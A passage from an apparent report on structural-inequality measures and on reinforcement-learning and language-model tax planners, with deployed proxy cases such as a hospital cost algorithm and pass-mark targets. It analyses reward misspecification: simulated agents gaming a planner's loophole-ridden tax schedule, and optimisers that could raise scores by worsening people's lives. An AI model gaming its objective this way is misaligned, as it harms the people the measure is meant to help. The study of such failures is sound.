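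A different kind of latent model sorts places into types. Chantarat, Van Riper and Hardeman (2021), in *The intricacy of structural racism measurement*, measured segregation and black-white gaps in education, employment, income and home ownership in 2,338 census areas, each with at least 100,000 people, and used such a model to sort the areas into three classes. Chantarat (2022), in *Measuring Structural Racism*, describes each class by the probability that an area in it has a gap above the national median on each dimension.

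The classes have no clear order from least to most unequal. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Study of NYC vaccination rates proves validity of new structural racism measurement* (2021) describes Class A as segregated, with large gaps in everything. Class B is racially diverse, with small gaps except in income. Class C has larger gaps than Class A in education and employment but smaller ones in income and home ownership. These classes probably describe inequality more accurately than a single number would, but a machine cannot minimise a category. A city could use the classes as a labelling rule, but before it could use them as an objective, someone would have to decide whether moving from Class A to Class C is an improvement.

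### Gaps between groups and levels of deprivation

These four measures differ in more than their arithmetic:

| Measure | Places | Ingredients | Method | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 37 states | 7 indicators | Factor model | Black residents are far behind white residents |
| Siegel and colleagues | 776 cities | 6 indicators | Factor model | Black residents are far behind white residents |
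| Chantarat and colleagues | 2,338 census areas | 5 indicators | Latent classes | No single score: three patterns of gaps |
| Dyer and colleagues | 71,917 census tracts | 42 variables in 9 domains | Sum of standardised scores | Residents of any race lack resources |

Three of the measures score gaps between groups, while the Structural Racism Effect Index scores how deprived a place is. In a hypothetical rich city, 4 per cent of white residents and 16 per cent of black residents are poor. In a hypothetical poor city, the figures are 30 and 36 per cent. The ratio of black to white poverty is 4 in the rich city and 1.2 in the poor one, so a measure of gaps ranks the rich city as worse. A measure of deprivation ranks the poor city as worse. A black family choosing where to live might also prefer the rich city, because the black poverty rate there is less than half that of the poor city.

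Real rankings show the same pattern. In Siegel and colleagues' model, where the average city scores zero, San Francisco scores 3.45 and Minneapolis 2.67, while Detroit scores −0.25 and Camden, New Jersey, −0.69. Detroit and Camden are among the poorest cities in America, but their white residents are also poor, which keeps the ratios low. The small city of Washington, Georgia, has the highest score, 6.46, and its black poverty rate is 31 times the white rate. A ratio that large usually means that the lower rate is close to zero, and in a small city a few more poor white households could cut the ratio sharply.

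The national maps disagree as well. Brown and colleagues found the highest levels of structural racism in the Midwest and Northeast. Lawrence, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Manifestations of Structural Racism and Inequities in Cardiovascular Health Across US Neighborhoods*, used the Structural Racism Effect Index and found that 56.8 per cent of the highest-scoring fifth of tracts are in the South and 9.4 per cent in the Northeast. The South has 36 per cent of all tracts and the Northeast 18.5 per cent. Some of the difference may arise because one study measured states and the other neighbourhoods. Even so, a government using these measures to allocate money would send it to different regions depending on which one it chose.

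Dyer and colleagues kept their index almost entirely free of racial data, partly so that universities and public bodies could use it lawfully after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on admissions. They acknowledge that it gives high scores to parts of Appalachia with few black, Latino or Indigenous residents, whether or not discrimination caused the deprivation there. This is partly an advantage for the definition of structural inequality used here. Sandy is white, so a measure of the black-white gap could not reflect her difficulties, but an index of deprivation might reflect those of her district.

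Deprivation and gaps also seem to affect health in different ways. *County-Level Structural Racism Indices and Racial Disparities in Lung Cancer Care* found that deprivation was associated with differences in the care of both black and white patients, whereas higher structural racism was associated with larger disparities between them. White patients in more segregated counties tended to survive longer than those in less segregated ones, which a measure of deprivation alone would not have shown.

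Both kinds of measure would need safeguards if used as objectives, because a machine could improve the scores without helping disadvantaged residents. It could halve the poverty ratio in the rich city by doubling white poverty from 4 to 8 per cent. It could get a similar result by pricing poor black families out of the city, since the ratio covers only those who remain. The Structural Racism Effect Index includes median rent in its wealth domain, presumably because high rents are a sign of a rich area. If so, a landlord who raised Sandy's rent would have improved her neighbourhood's score.

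### How far the measures agree

Correlations between measures show whether one could substitute for another. *Neighborhood Indices, Income, and Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Syndrome at the Census Tract Level* compared seven neighbourhood indices and found correlations from 0.46 to 0.94. The lowest was between the Area Deprivation Index and the Environmental Justice Index, which put only 38.4 per cent of tracts in the same quarter of the ranking, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

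The highest correlation, 0.94, was between the Structural Racism Effect Index and the Child Opportunity Index, a measure of the conditions in which children grow up. The Structural Racism Effect Index also had a correlation of 0.88 with median household income, so someone could reproduce most of its ranking from tract incomes alone. Knowing which of the nine domains is worst in a given place may still be useful, but the overall score is hard to distinguish from a measure of income.

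Even indices with a correlation of 0.94 can classify individual places differently. The two most similar indices put 74.1 per cent of tracts in the same quarter, so switching between them would change which neighbourhoods qualified for a programme that funded the worst quarter. Measures that mix race and class agree less predictably. *Racialized economic segregation and inequities in treatment initiation and survival*, a study of breast cancer patients, reports correlations from 0.380 to 0.868 among four area measures. The lowest was between the share of residents who are black and an index of socioeconomic status.

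Agreement between measures would not prove that they capture structural inequality, because they could share an error. Siegel and colleagues concede that there is no "gold standard" for checking a measure of structural racism. Researchers usually check whether a measure predicts a health outcome that they expect structural racism to cause, with mixed results.

Dyer and colleagues report that their index explained 50 per cent of the variation in life expectancy between tracts, against 28 to 45 per cent for four other indices. Life expectancy averaged 82.6 years in the tenth of tracts with the most resources and 73.0 in the tenth with the fewest. But the life expectancy figures are estimates from a model that uses income and education, which are also part of the index, and Dyer and colleagues warn that this may make the association look stronger than it is. They write in their abstract that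 the index was more strongly associated with every health outcome than the other indices were, but in their results the Area Deprivation Index predicted high blood pressure better and the Child Opportunity Index predicted asthma better.

The city scores predict less. Siegel and colleagues compared them with the ratio of black to white gun homicide rates in 315 cities and found a correlation of 0.24, so the scores explained about 6 per cent of the variation. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a homicide ratio about 20 per cent higher. They cite an earlier study that found the same 20 per cent using segregation alone, and they take the match as support for their measure. The match could equally suggest that the other five indicators added little, at least for this outcome.

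Chantarat and colleagues reported that, in the early months of New York's COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the median share of residents with two doses was 6.9 per cent in Class A areas, 5.5 per cent in Class B and 5.2 per cent in Class C. The segregated areas with large gaps in everything therefore had the highest rates. One possible reason is that the rates cover all residents, and areas with large income gaps contain many well-off people. The university announced in a headline that the vaccination rates had proved the measure valid. The classes do pick up real differences between places, but higher vaccination rates in Class A can hardly confirm that the classes measure harm.

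Chantarat later added a jailing gap to the measure and studied about 28,000 births in Minnesota in 2018. Black parents born in the United States had a higher risk of premature or underweight babies than white parents in the same type of area. But their risk did not differ significantly among the three types, so knowing the type of area didn't help predict risk for the people the measure is mainly about. The study included only 2,782 births to these parents, so it might have missed a modest difference.

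Wien, Miller and Kramer (2023), in *Structural racism theory, measurement, and methods*, point out that all the latent models depend on the assumption that structural racism is the only thing the indicators have in common. In the city data, the hidden factor might partly be the prosperity of white newcomers, because ratios for poverty, income, managerial jobs and schooling all rise together wherever white residents are unusually well off, as they are in San Francisco and Washington, D.C. An analyst could test this by adding the level of white income to the model and checking how much of the factor remains.

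The arithmetic also doesn't match the definition that most of these researchers quote. Dean and Thorpe recommend index measures to capture how institutions interact. But when an index is a sum, an extra eviction adds the same amount whether the local schools are good or terrible, and a factor model with one hidden quantity has no term for interaction either. Latent classes come closer, since they record which gaps occur together. None of these measures shows one institution making another worse over time, as the feedback in Young's account of the suburbs requires. To show that, researchers need repeated measurements of the same places.

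### Scale and missing data

A measure that works for a city can fail for a neighbourhood. The dissimilarity index, the standard measure of segregation, gives the share of one group who would have to move for both groups to be spread evenly:

D = ½ Σᵢ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|

Here bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of black and white people in small area i, and B and W are the totals for the larger area. Suppose a city has two tracts with equal populations, and every block is 90 per cent black in one and 10 per cent black in the other. D is 0.8 for the whole city, which is very high, but zero within each tract, because all the blocks there have the same racial mix.

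In *A Multidimensional Approach to Measure Structural Racism*, Adams, Musci and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,219 New York City census tracts into five profiles using eight indicators, including the dissimilarity index calculated within each tract. The index's average was nearly the same in all five profiles, so they dropped it and refitted the model. The index had missed most of the city's segregation, which lies between tracts rather than within them. A machine given that indicator as a target could report success while the city remained one of the most segregated in the country.

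Small areas also make gap measures less reliable, especially where the groups are most segregated, because few members of one group live there. Tracts in the worst of the five profiles averaged 18 shootings over five years, compared with 0.3 in the best. But the worst profile contains only 32 tracts, and white residents make up about 2 per cent of their population, or some eighty people in a typical tract. The census survey reaches only a fraction of them, so the unusually high white unemployment rate that Adams and colleagues found in this profile might come from a handful of respondents.

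Researchers usually leave out places they cannot score. Siegel and colleagues could not score cities with fewer than 1,000 black residents or without a local jail, and the 776 cities they did score contain 52 per cent of the black population of American cities. They used jailing figures from 2010 because newer ones were not yet available. Dyer and colleagues covered more than 97 per cent of the whole population, but they had to give every tract its county's jail rate and omit voting, for which no national data existed. These gaps would matter more in an objective than in a study, because an optimiser takes no account of whatever a measure omits.

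*Developing an Index to Measure Structural Racism* (Amissah, Crump and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a more comprehensive index that would work for both black and Hispanic Americans, whom most earlier measures had neglected. The team used a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals separately, see where they disagree and then rate them again. The ten panellists were five researchers on health equity, three leaders of community organisations and two specialists in social stratification. In the first round, the panel kept an indicator if at least four of the seven people who responded rated it very or strongly important. After three rounds, it had approved 144 indicators, covering areas such as access to credit, housing discrimination, schooling, jobs and health care.

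The team then looked for county or postal-area data that covered at least 80 per cent of the country and included both groups. Federal data on crime, business ownership and child welfare were available only for whole states. Police forces report crime voluntarily, and some smaller ones do not report it. Sources publish monthly, yearly or every two years, and they define the same terms differently. No data existed for several indicators, so the team used stand-ins. For police bias, for example, they used the numbers of stops and violent encounters by race, which also depend on where officers patrol and where crimes occur.

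As of February 2026, the team had no finished index and had not decided how to weight the indicators. In terms of the four measurement levels, the panel had systematized the concept, but the team still lacked an instrument. A definition that covers more of the concept than Siegel and colleagues' six indicators is currently harder to compute in full. Better public data would ease this trade-off, and governments could collect some of the missing figures, such as evictions and voting by race, if they chose to.

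### Unfairness passed on from earlier decisions

All the measures so far describe results, and a gap in results does not show whether current decision-makers treat people differently. Economists have traditionally studied that treatment directly, using audit studies that send employers identical applications under different names. An audit detects discrimination by those employers but takes the rest of the CV as given, including any experience an applicant lacks because of someone else's discrimination.

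In *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), the economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas joined the two approaches. They define total discrimination as the difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups. The direct part is the difference in treatment between people with the same record. The systemic part is the rest, which arises because equally qualified people have different records. One of their examples is a hiring rule that ignores race but rejects people with criminal records, in a place where the police have discriminated.

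An example shows how the parts add up. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally good at a job. Earlier employers gave work experience to 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A new employer interviews 50 per cent of experienced applicants and 20 per cent of the others, whatever their sex.

| New employer's policy | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Total gap | Direct part | Systemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
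| Same rates for both sexes | 38 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Rates for women 5 points lower | 38 | 27 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Rates for women 6 points higher | 38 | 38 | 0 | −6 | 6 |

An ordinary audit would clear the employer in the top row, although that employer interviews six fewer women than men. The same audit would find the employer in the bottom row biased against men, although that employer interviews equally good men and women in equal numbers. People will disagree about whether the bottom-row employer is behaving fairly, and although the decomposition doesn't settle this, they can use it to state precisely what they disagree about.

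To measure the systemic part in a real labour market, Bohren, Hull and Imas proposed an *iterated* audit. Researchers first test how one set of employers treats the two groups. They then build the resulting difference in experience into the CVs they send to later employers, and observe how much of the early disadvantage carries over. This method comes closer than any other in this section to observing structural inequality as it operates, because it tracks how one institution's decisions affect another's, which an index does not.

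The method's main weakness is that its result depends on who counts as "equally qualified". If it compares adults with the same skills, it leaves out the effects of unequal schools. If it compares children of the same ability, much more of the final gap counts as systemic. Sowell's followers would want to compare adults, and Green's would want to compare children. The method is also expensive. An iterated audit can study a chain of two hiring decisions, but it cannot produce a score for a city, and it is of little use in a case like Sandy's, where the trouble came from prices rather than anyone's choice between applicants.

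### Letting the data choose the groups

Every measure above compares groups that a researcher picked in advance. Picking groups is harder under Roemer's theory, which compares people with different circumstances, because each combination of circumstances defines a separate type of person. Six circumstances with three values each produce 729 types, so a survey of 5,000 people has about seven people per type. Averages over so few people differ a good deal by chance, so using all the types will overstate inequality of opportunity, while using only two or three will understate it.

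*The Roots of Inequality* (Brunori, Hufe and Mahler, 2023) uses an algorithm to find the balance. A regression tree begins with everyone in one group and tests which circumstance is most strongly associated with income. If the association is statistically significant, the tree splits the group by that circumstance and repeats the test within each part. It stops when no remaining association is significant. The final groups are the types, and inequality between their average incomes is the estimate of unequal opportunity. In a larger version of the divided town, the tree would split the residents by riverbank and stop, while in the mixed town it would split them by their parents' schooling instead.

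Brunori, Hufe and Mahler applied trees, and "forests" that average many trees, to 31 European countries. They found that arbitrary choices in older methods had distorted both the estimates and the ranking of countries. With trees, a programmer no longer has to guess which combinations of sex, birthplace and parental background matter. Tang and colleagues found that black women's incomes differ twofold between areas, and a tree could detect a split like this without anyone proposing it.

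People still have to supply the list of circumstances. The stopping rule also makes the estimate depend on the survey's size. A larger survey makes smaller differences statistically significant, so the tree grows more branches and the estimate of inequality of opportunity usually rises, even for the same population. A government that promised to reduce the estimate could probably do so by cutting the survey's budget and sampling fewer people, without reducing inequality.

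## Simulated economies and games in which a system was trained to redistribute

Researchers have trained computer systems to reduce inequality in simulated economies and in small games that people play for money. Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. The researchers define the reward, so the experiments show what happens when a system optimises for a stated social objective.

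### Taxes in a world of four workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates four workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The workers start in different places and earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house, depending on a fixed skill level. Each learns to balance coins against effort. Without being told to specialise, the two least skilled workers learned to earn their coins by selling materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses.

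A planner sets the income tax by choosing a rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods. Every worker then gets an equal share of the revenue. The planner can see workers' incomes and possessions but not their skills. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that training is unstable because the planner and the workers learn at the same time, so each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first and then gradually raised the maximum tax rate.

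The planner's reward is equality times productivity:

R = [1 − G × N/(N − 1)] × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)

G is the Gini coefficient, N is the number of workers, and each x is the number of coins one worker has after tax. The factor N/(N − 1) makes equality exactly zero when one worker has all the coins.

The product looks like an even-handed compromise between two goals, but it contains a definite view of whose income matters. For four workers, ranked from poorest to richest, it multiplies out to

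R = 2x₁ + 1⅓x₂ + ⅔x₃ + 0x₄

A coin for the poorest worker counts three times as much as a coin for the second richest, and a coin for the richest adds nothing. A planner with this reward never gains by destroying income, so it has no incentive to level down. But its reward also doesn't fall if the richest worker's income drops to that of the second richest. Among the four plans for the divided town, it would choose the leaky transfer (73 points) over raising every income by a fifth (64), doing nothing (53) or destroying northern incomes (40). The reward, like the Gini itself, would be the same for the divided town and the mixed town.

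Compared with an economy without taxes, the trained planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. Its reward was 16 per cent higher than that of the next best system, a tax based on a formula the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. That comparison somewhat favours the planner, because Zheng and colleagues set up the Saez tax for a different objective, which gives more weight to people with low incomes. When they tested the planner's tax on people who earned real money in the game, it balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez tax.

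### The comparison with the Saez tax

Saez's formula gives the tax rate on the next coin earned at a particular income:

rate = (1 − w) / (1 − w + a × e)

The weight w is how much society values an extra coin for people above that income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. The number a rises with the ratio of people who earn about that much to people who earn more. The elasticity e measures how strongly earnings fall when taxes rise. If w is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.87, the rate is 31 per cent. If e is 3, the rate is only 12 per cent, because earnings fall more sharply as taxes rise.

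A second paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), first tested the planner in a simple economy of 100 workers who each make one decision, where economists know that the Saez tax is optimal. The planner arrived at almost the same tax. In the house-building world with four workers, it beat the Saez tax by 12 per cent on equality times productivity, even though the researchers had now tuned the Saez tax to that objective. It won by 8 per cent on a second objective, an average of the workers' wellbeing weighted towards those with low incomes. With ten workers, the margins were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

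The Saez tax does worse in this world because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax affects no one else. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone. The two least skilled workers then earned less, although their incomes never came near that bracket. A standard estimate from past incomes put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to such interactions.

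The ordinary tax systems also ranked differently under the two objectives. The Saez tax always scored higher than a version of the US federal income tax on weighted wellbeing, but the federal tax often scored higher on equality times productivity. Judging which of the two was fairer therefore required choosing an objective first.

### How the workers gamed the tax

In both papers, high earners learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes. They could do this because the planner's tax rates did not rise steadily with income. In the 2021 paper, the planner settled on its highest rates for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates for incomes between 160 and 510.

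A simplified version taxes income at 10 per cent up to 40 coins, 60 per cent from 40 to 160, and 10 per cent above that. A worker who earns 200 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins a year, or 160 altogether. A worker who earns 400 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 100, because 120 coins are taxed at 60 per cent instead of 240. If the rates were 10, 30 and 50 per cent, earning everything in one year would raise the total tax from 120 coins to 160. Zheng and colleagues did not see workers shift their income this way under the federal tax, whose rates rise with income.

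The planner had thus created the loophole itself. It still achieved the highest reward because it trained alongside workers who were exploiting the loophole and could adjust for the resulting losses. But it could adjust only for tactics available to the simulated workers, who could not emigrate, hide income or lobby for a lower rate. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2021 that their results were not ready for use as real policy.

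### Planners and workers made from language models

In 2025 several teams rebuilt the experiment with newer methods. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used a language model both for the planner and for 100 workers. Each worker has a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regards high taxes as a punishment for success, and a skill level drawn from American census data. The planner proposes changes to the tax rates, sees the resulting score and tries again. Its objective divides each worker's wellbeing by their income before tax and adds up the results:

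S = Σ uᵢ/zᵢ

Dividing by income gives poorer workers more weight, but it also means that a tax can raise the score by making a worker worse off. Suppose a worker with an income of 100 has a wellbeing of 10, which adds 0.10 to the score. If a tax discourages this worker so much that income falls to 50 and wellbeing to 9, the contribution rises to 0.18. This does not seem to have happened, since Karten and colleagues report that pre-tax incomes stayed stable, but a stronger optimiser might find such a tax.

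The planner scored 93 per cent higher than the US federal rates, and a Saez schedule tuned by trial and error scored 114 per cent higher. The paper's abstract reports an improvement on Saez taxes, but the tuned Saez schedule scored higher than the planner in both main comparisons, partly because the tuning started from the language model's solution.

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave their planner, a language model, a written instruction instead of a formula. They told it to set tax rates to build the society "that you consider best for society". Each time it set taxes, it received a list of everyone's income and wealth, along with recent figures for productivity and equality. The researchers scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity. In a simulation of 50 households over 120 months, the planner did about as well as the Saez and federal taxes for the first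 40 months and better than both after that.

This is some evidence that a language model can turn a vague instruction into sensible taxes. But the prompt included the two figures that made up the final score and explained that a higher equality figure meant a more equal society, which strongly hinted at what the researchers valued. The model had no figures on differences between groups or on how long people stayed poor, and the score would not have shown whether it took either into account.

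The results also depend on how the simulated economy works. In the AI Economist, having no taxes always led to the highest productivity. In TaxAgent, having no taxes led to low productivity and more than 10 per cent unemployment, compared with 2 to 5 per cent under the other systems. Planners trained in these two economies could therefore learn opposite lessons about taxes.

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the planner's lack of information about workers' skills. The system watches how workers behave, infers a hidden trait for each, such as skill, and predicts how they will respond to a policy. The planner can then train on these predictions instead of on the workers. In the AI Economist's simulated economy, it achieved clearly more equality than a standard learner, with about the same productivity. It learned which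 workers were less skilled, but could use that information only to set taxes, because the traits never change.

### Whether simulated workers behave like people

A planner trained on simulated people learns how those people respond, and language models can be poor substitutes for real people. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model residents and no planner. Twenty residents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, the residents still held 96.7 per cent of the money. The simulated residents spent 3 to 4 per cent of the windfall, while people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent.

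Money also did not reach workers through their jobs. When Regmi and colleagues increased tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but wages hardly changed and owners changed the prices of only 0.3 per cent of menu items. Someone who used this town to model a real one might conclude that cash grants do nothing for local shops.

Switching to a different language model changed every measured outcome. Wang and colleagues had reported that TaxAgent worked with other models, but they appear to have changed only the planner's model, not the households'. The length of a simulation also matters. After two weeks in the simulated town, only 21 per cent of residents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, so the order of rich and poor looked almost fixed. In 12-week runs, 45 per cent moved.

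### What recent rewards trade away

In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the tax experiments to several governments that compete for investment. Each government's reward is the logarithm of output, multiplied by one minus the Gini. They used the logarithm to keep the numbers small enough for stable training, but it also means that changes in output barely affect the reward. When output is about 5 million, a 10 per cent rise increases its logarithm by only 0.6 per cent. A government with a Gini of 0.30 would gain more reward by lowering it to 0.295.

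The results are consistent with these weights. With two governments, the new method produced 5 per cent lower income inequality and 4.1 per cent higher output than a standard learner, although households consumed slightly less. With five governments, it had the lowest inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods tested, but the lowest output. Even the choice of monetary unit affects how the objective trades output against equality, a trade-off that voters argue about. If Guo and colleagues had counted output in thousands, the same 10 per cent rise would have increased the first factor by 1.1 per cent.

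*CoRe-MARL* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among relief centres that share emergency supplies. The trained system narrowed the gap in service between centres by 33 per cent compared with no sharing, and improved service at the worst-served centre by 50 per cent. But the share of demand met across the whole network fell from 67 per cent to 63 per cent. The researchers openly accepted this drop, since they had written the reward to put the worst-served communities first.

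### Votes in place of a formula

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, working mainly at the AI company DeepMind, trained a system to find the way of sharing money that most players would vote for. They did this to try to avoid writing a formula for fairness.

Four people play the game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, such as 2, though in some games everyone receives 10. Players decide how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. The table shows one round under three standard rules, if the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute all 2 of theirs.

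| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richest player ends with | Each other player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins that players contributed | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a practical weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, people can benefit from others' contributions without making their own, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in the table would have earned more by keeping all 10 coins, and in the experiment the richest players never learned to contribute more.

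Koster and colleagues collected data from thousands of people and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted, because training the system on live players would have taken too long and cost too much. The system learned to win the votes of these imitated players. The researchers then tested its rule on new people, who played under it and one of the standard rules before voting for the one they preferred. They used the new data to improve the imitations and repeated the process.

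The final rule paid people mainly according to the share of their own coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 63.3 per cent against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. It had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal games, where it won 47.4 per cent of votes.

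A second round of training used simulated players who maximised their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, the resulting rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who formed a majority of the voters. But when real people played, the richest player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank and everyone lost, including those three. Overall, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the rule trained on imitated humans. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did equally well.

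A planner that redistributes therefore needs an accurate model of how the people who pay will react, and the usual assumption of self-interest was not accurate enough here. The experiment shows that a rule had to account for the richest players withdrawing, not that they were right to do so.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that voting also has a moral weakness, because a majority can use it against a minority. They thought the danger was smaller in their game, where the disadvantaged are the majority, but in a real city a disadvantaged group may be a small minority. In a three-voter version of Karten and colleagues' simulation, two workers kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

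### What the planners could not change

All these systems redistribute what people earn or receive, but none can change why some people start with more. In the AI Economist, one worker earns 22.2 coins per house and another earns 11.3, whatever the tax rate. Koster and colleagues assigned starting coins at random and told players that these amounts would stay the same for all 34 rounds. Karten and colleagues list static skills as a limitation of their work. In Guo and colleagues' model, skills change, but by chance rather than through government action.

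The clearest case is a map that Zheng and colleagues used in 2021, in which impassable water separates a half with more resources from a half with fewer. The planner adapted its taxes to which workers lived on the richer side, and it scored well. But it could only set tax rates, so it could compensate people for the water but not build a bridge, and the old inequality would return at once if the planner were switched off.

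Taxes did change some earnings before redistribution. In the 2021 experiments, the less skilled workers earned 9 per cent more from trade under the planner's tax than under the other systems, because the most skilled worker bought more from them. A transfer can also have lasting effects if it keeps people in the game. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a game in which paying people in proportion to their contributions increases cooperation at first, but those with few resources can then no longer take part, so the others' advantage may keep growing. A planner that kept poorer players solvent there could change how the gap grows as well as its current size. Koster's players could not drop out this way, because they received new coins every round.

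The limit comes from the actions and time spans that researchers chose, not from reinforcement learning itself. They could let a planner spend tax revenue on a bridge or on training that raises skills. But if the planner works for only ten tax years, such projects might cost more than they return in that time. Karten and colleagues expect that letting skills change would require much longer simulations and might make the learning unstable. Researchers would also need to change the reward, because equality times productivity gives two societies with the same incomes the same score, even if one needs large transfers every year and the other needs none.

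## Deployed algorithms and public targets built on a stand-in measure

Hospitals, schools and governments also use stand-in measures to make decisions, and the resulting mistakes affect real people. Some of these mistakes are examples of Goodhart's law, like the simulated workers' tax dodging. But a proxy can also mislead from the start, without anyone gaming it, as one did in American health care.

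### A health-care program that predicted costs

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Because this help is expensive, hospitals use commercial software to try to identify the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used programs, using records from a large academic hospital. The program read a year of each patient's insurance claims, with race left out, and predicted the patient's medical costs for the next year rather than measuring need. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for extra help.

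The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. At the median score, care for black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and care for white patients $4,995, so the program was fair by the calibration criterion. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and their high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure were more severe.

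Black patients generate about $1,801 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including transport, job and childcare problems that make appointments hard to keep, low trust in doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate black patients' illness. As a result, black patients, who already received less care, also received less extra help through the program, although nobody had manipulated the measure.

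Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the problem in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No real program could match that figure, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the program was meant to predict. They also trained new programs on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the quantity a program learns to predict. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each program ranked highest.

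| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients, but it also identified fewer of the most expensive patients. The choice of label therefore depends on the programme's purpose, which for some hospitals includes saving money.

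Doctors did little to correct for the scores. They could enrol patients who scored well below the automatic cut-off, but 19.2 per cent of enrolled patients were black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. A label based on illness may still miss people whose conditions are undiagnosed because they rarely see a doctor. A better label changes who gets extra help but doesn't address why black patients receive less care.

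### Schools that taught to the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, introduced in American schools in 2002, was meant to raise the achievement of every pupil, including the weakest. It judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a standard called proficiency. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and three pupils would score 30, 57 and 90. A teacher has ten spare hours, each enough to raise one pupil's score by a point. Spending three hours with the middle pupil produces an extra pass, while spending all ten with the weakest leaves the pass rate unchanged.

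*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found this pattern in Chicago, both after the Act and after a similar local reform in 1996. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. An earlier version of the paper reports only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest. In a presentation of the work, Neal and Schanzenbach quoted a press report in which a teacher described being told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", cross off those who would pass anyway, and work with the rest.

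Test scores don't record how teachers spent their time, so Neal and Schanzenbach compared grades and years in which the pass mark was harder or easier to reach, and argued that teachers' attention shifted with it. The target helped many pupils, but it gave schools no reason to help those furthest behind.

C-SAIL, a research centre on school standards, recommends replacing the single pass mark with an index that has as many performance levels as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to the level they reach. A ten-point gain by the weakest pupil would then count. But if every point of growth counted equally, teachers might focus on the pupils who learn fastest. A target meant to narrow gaps would therefore have to give extra weight to gains by the weakest pupils.

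### Britain's child poverty line

In 1999 the British government promised to end child poverty within a generation. Its main measure was the share of children in households with less than 60 per cent of the median income, adjusted for household size. This share changes only when someone crosses the line. If the line is £300 a week and three families have £295, £200 and £100, giving £6 to the first family cuts the number in poverty by a third, while giving £150 to the last leaves the number unchanged. Critics used "poverty plus a pound" to describe a policy that meets such a target by moving people from just below the line to just above it.

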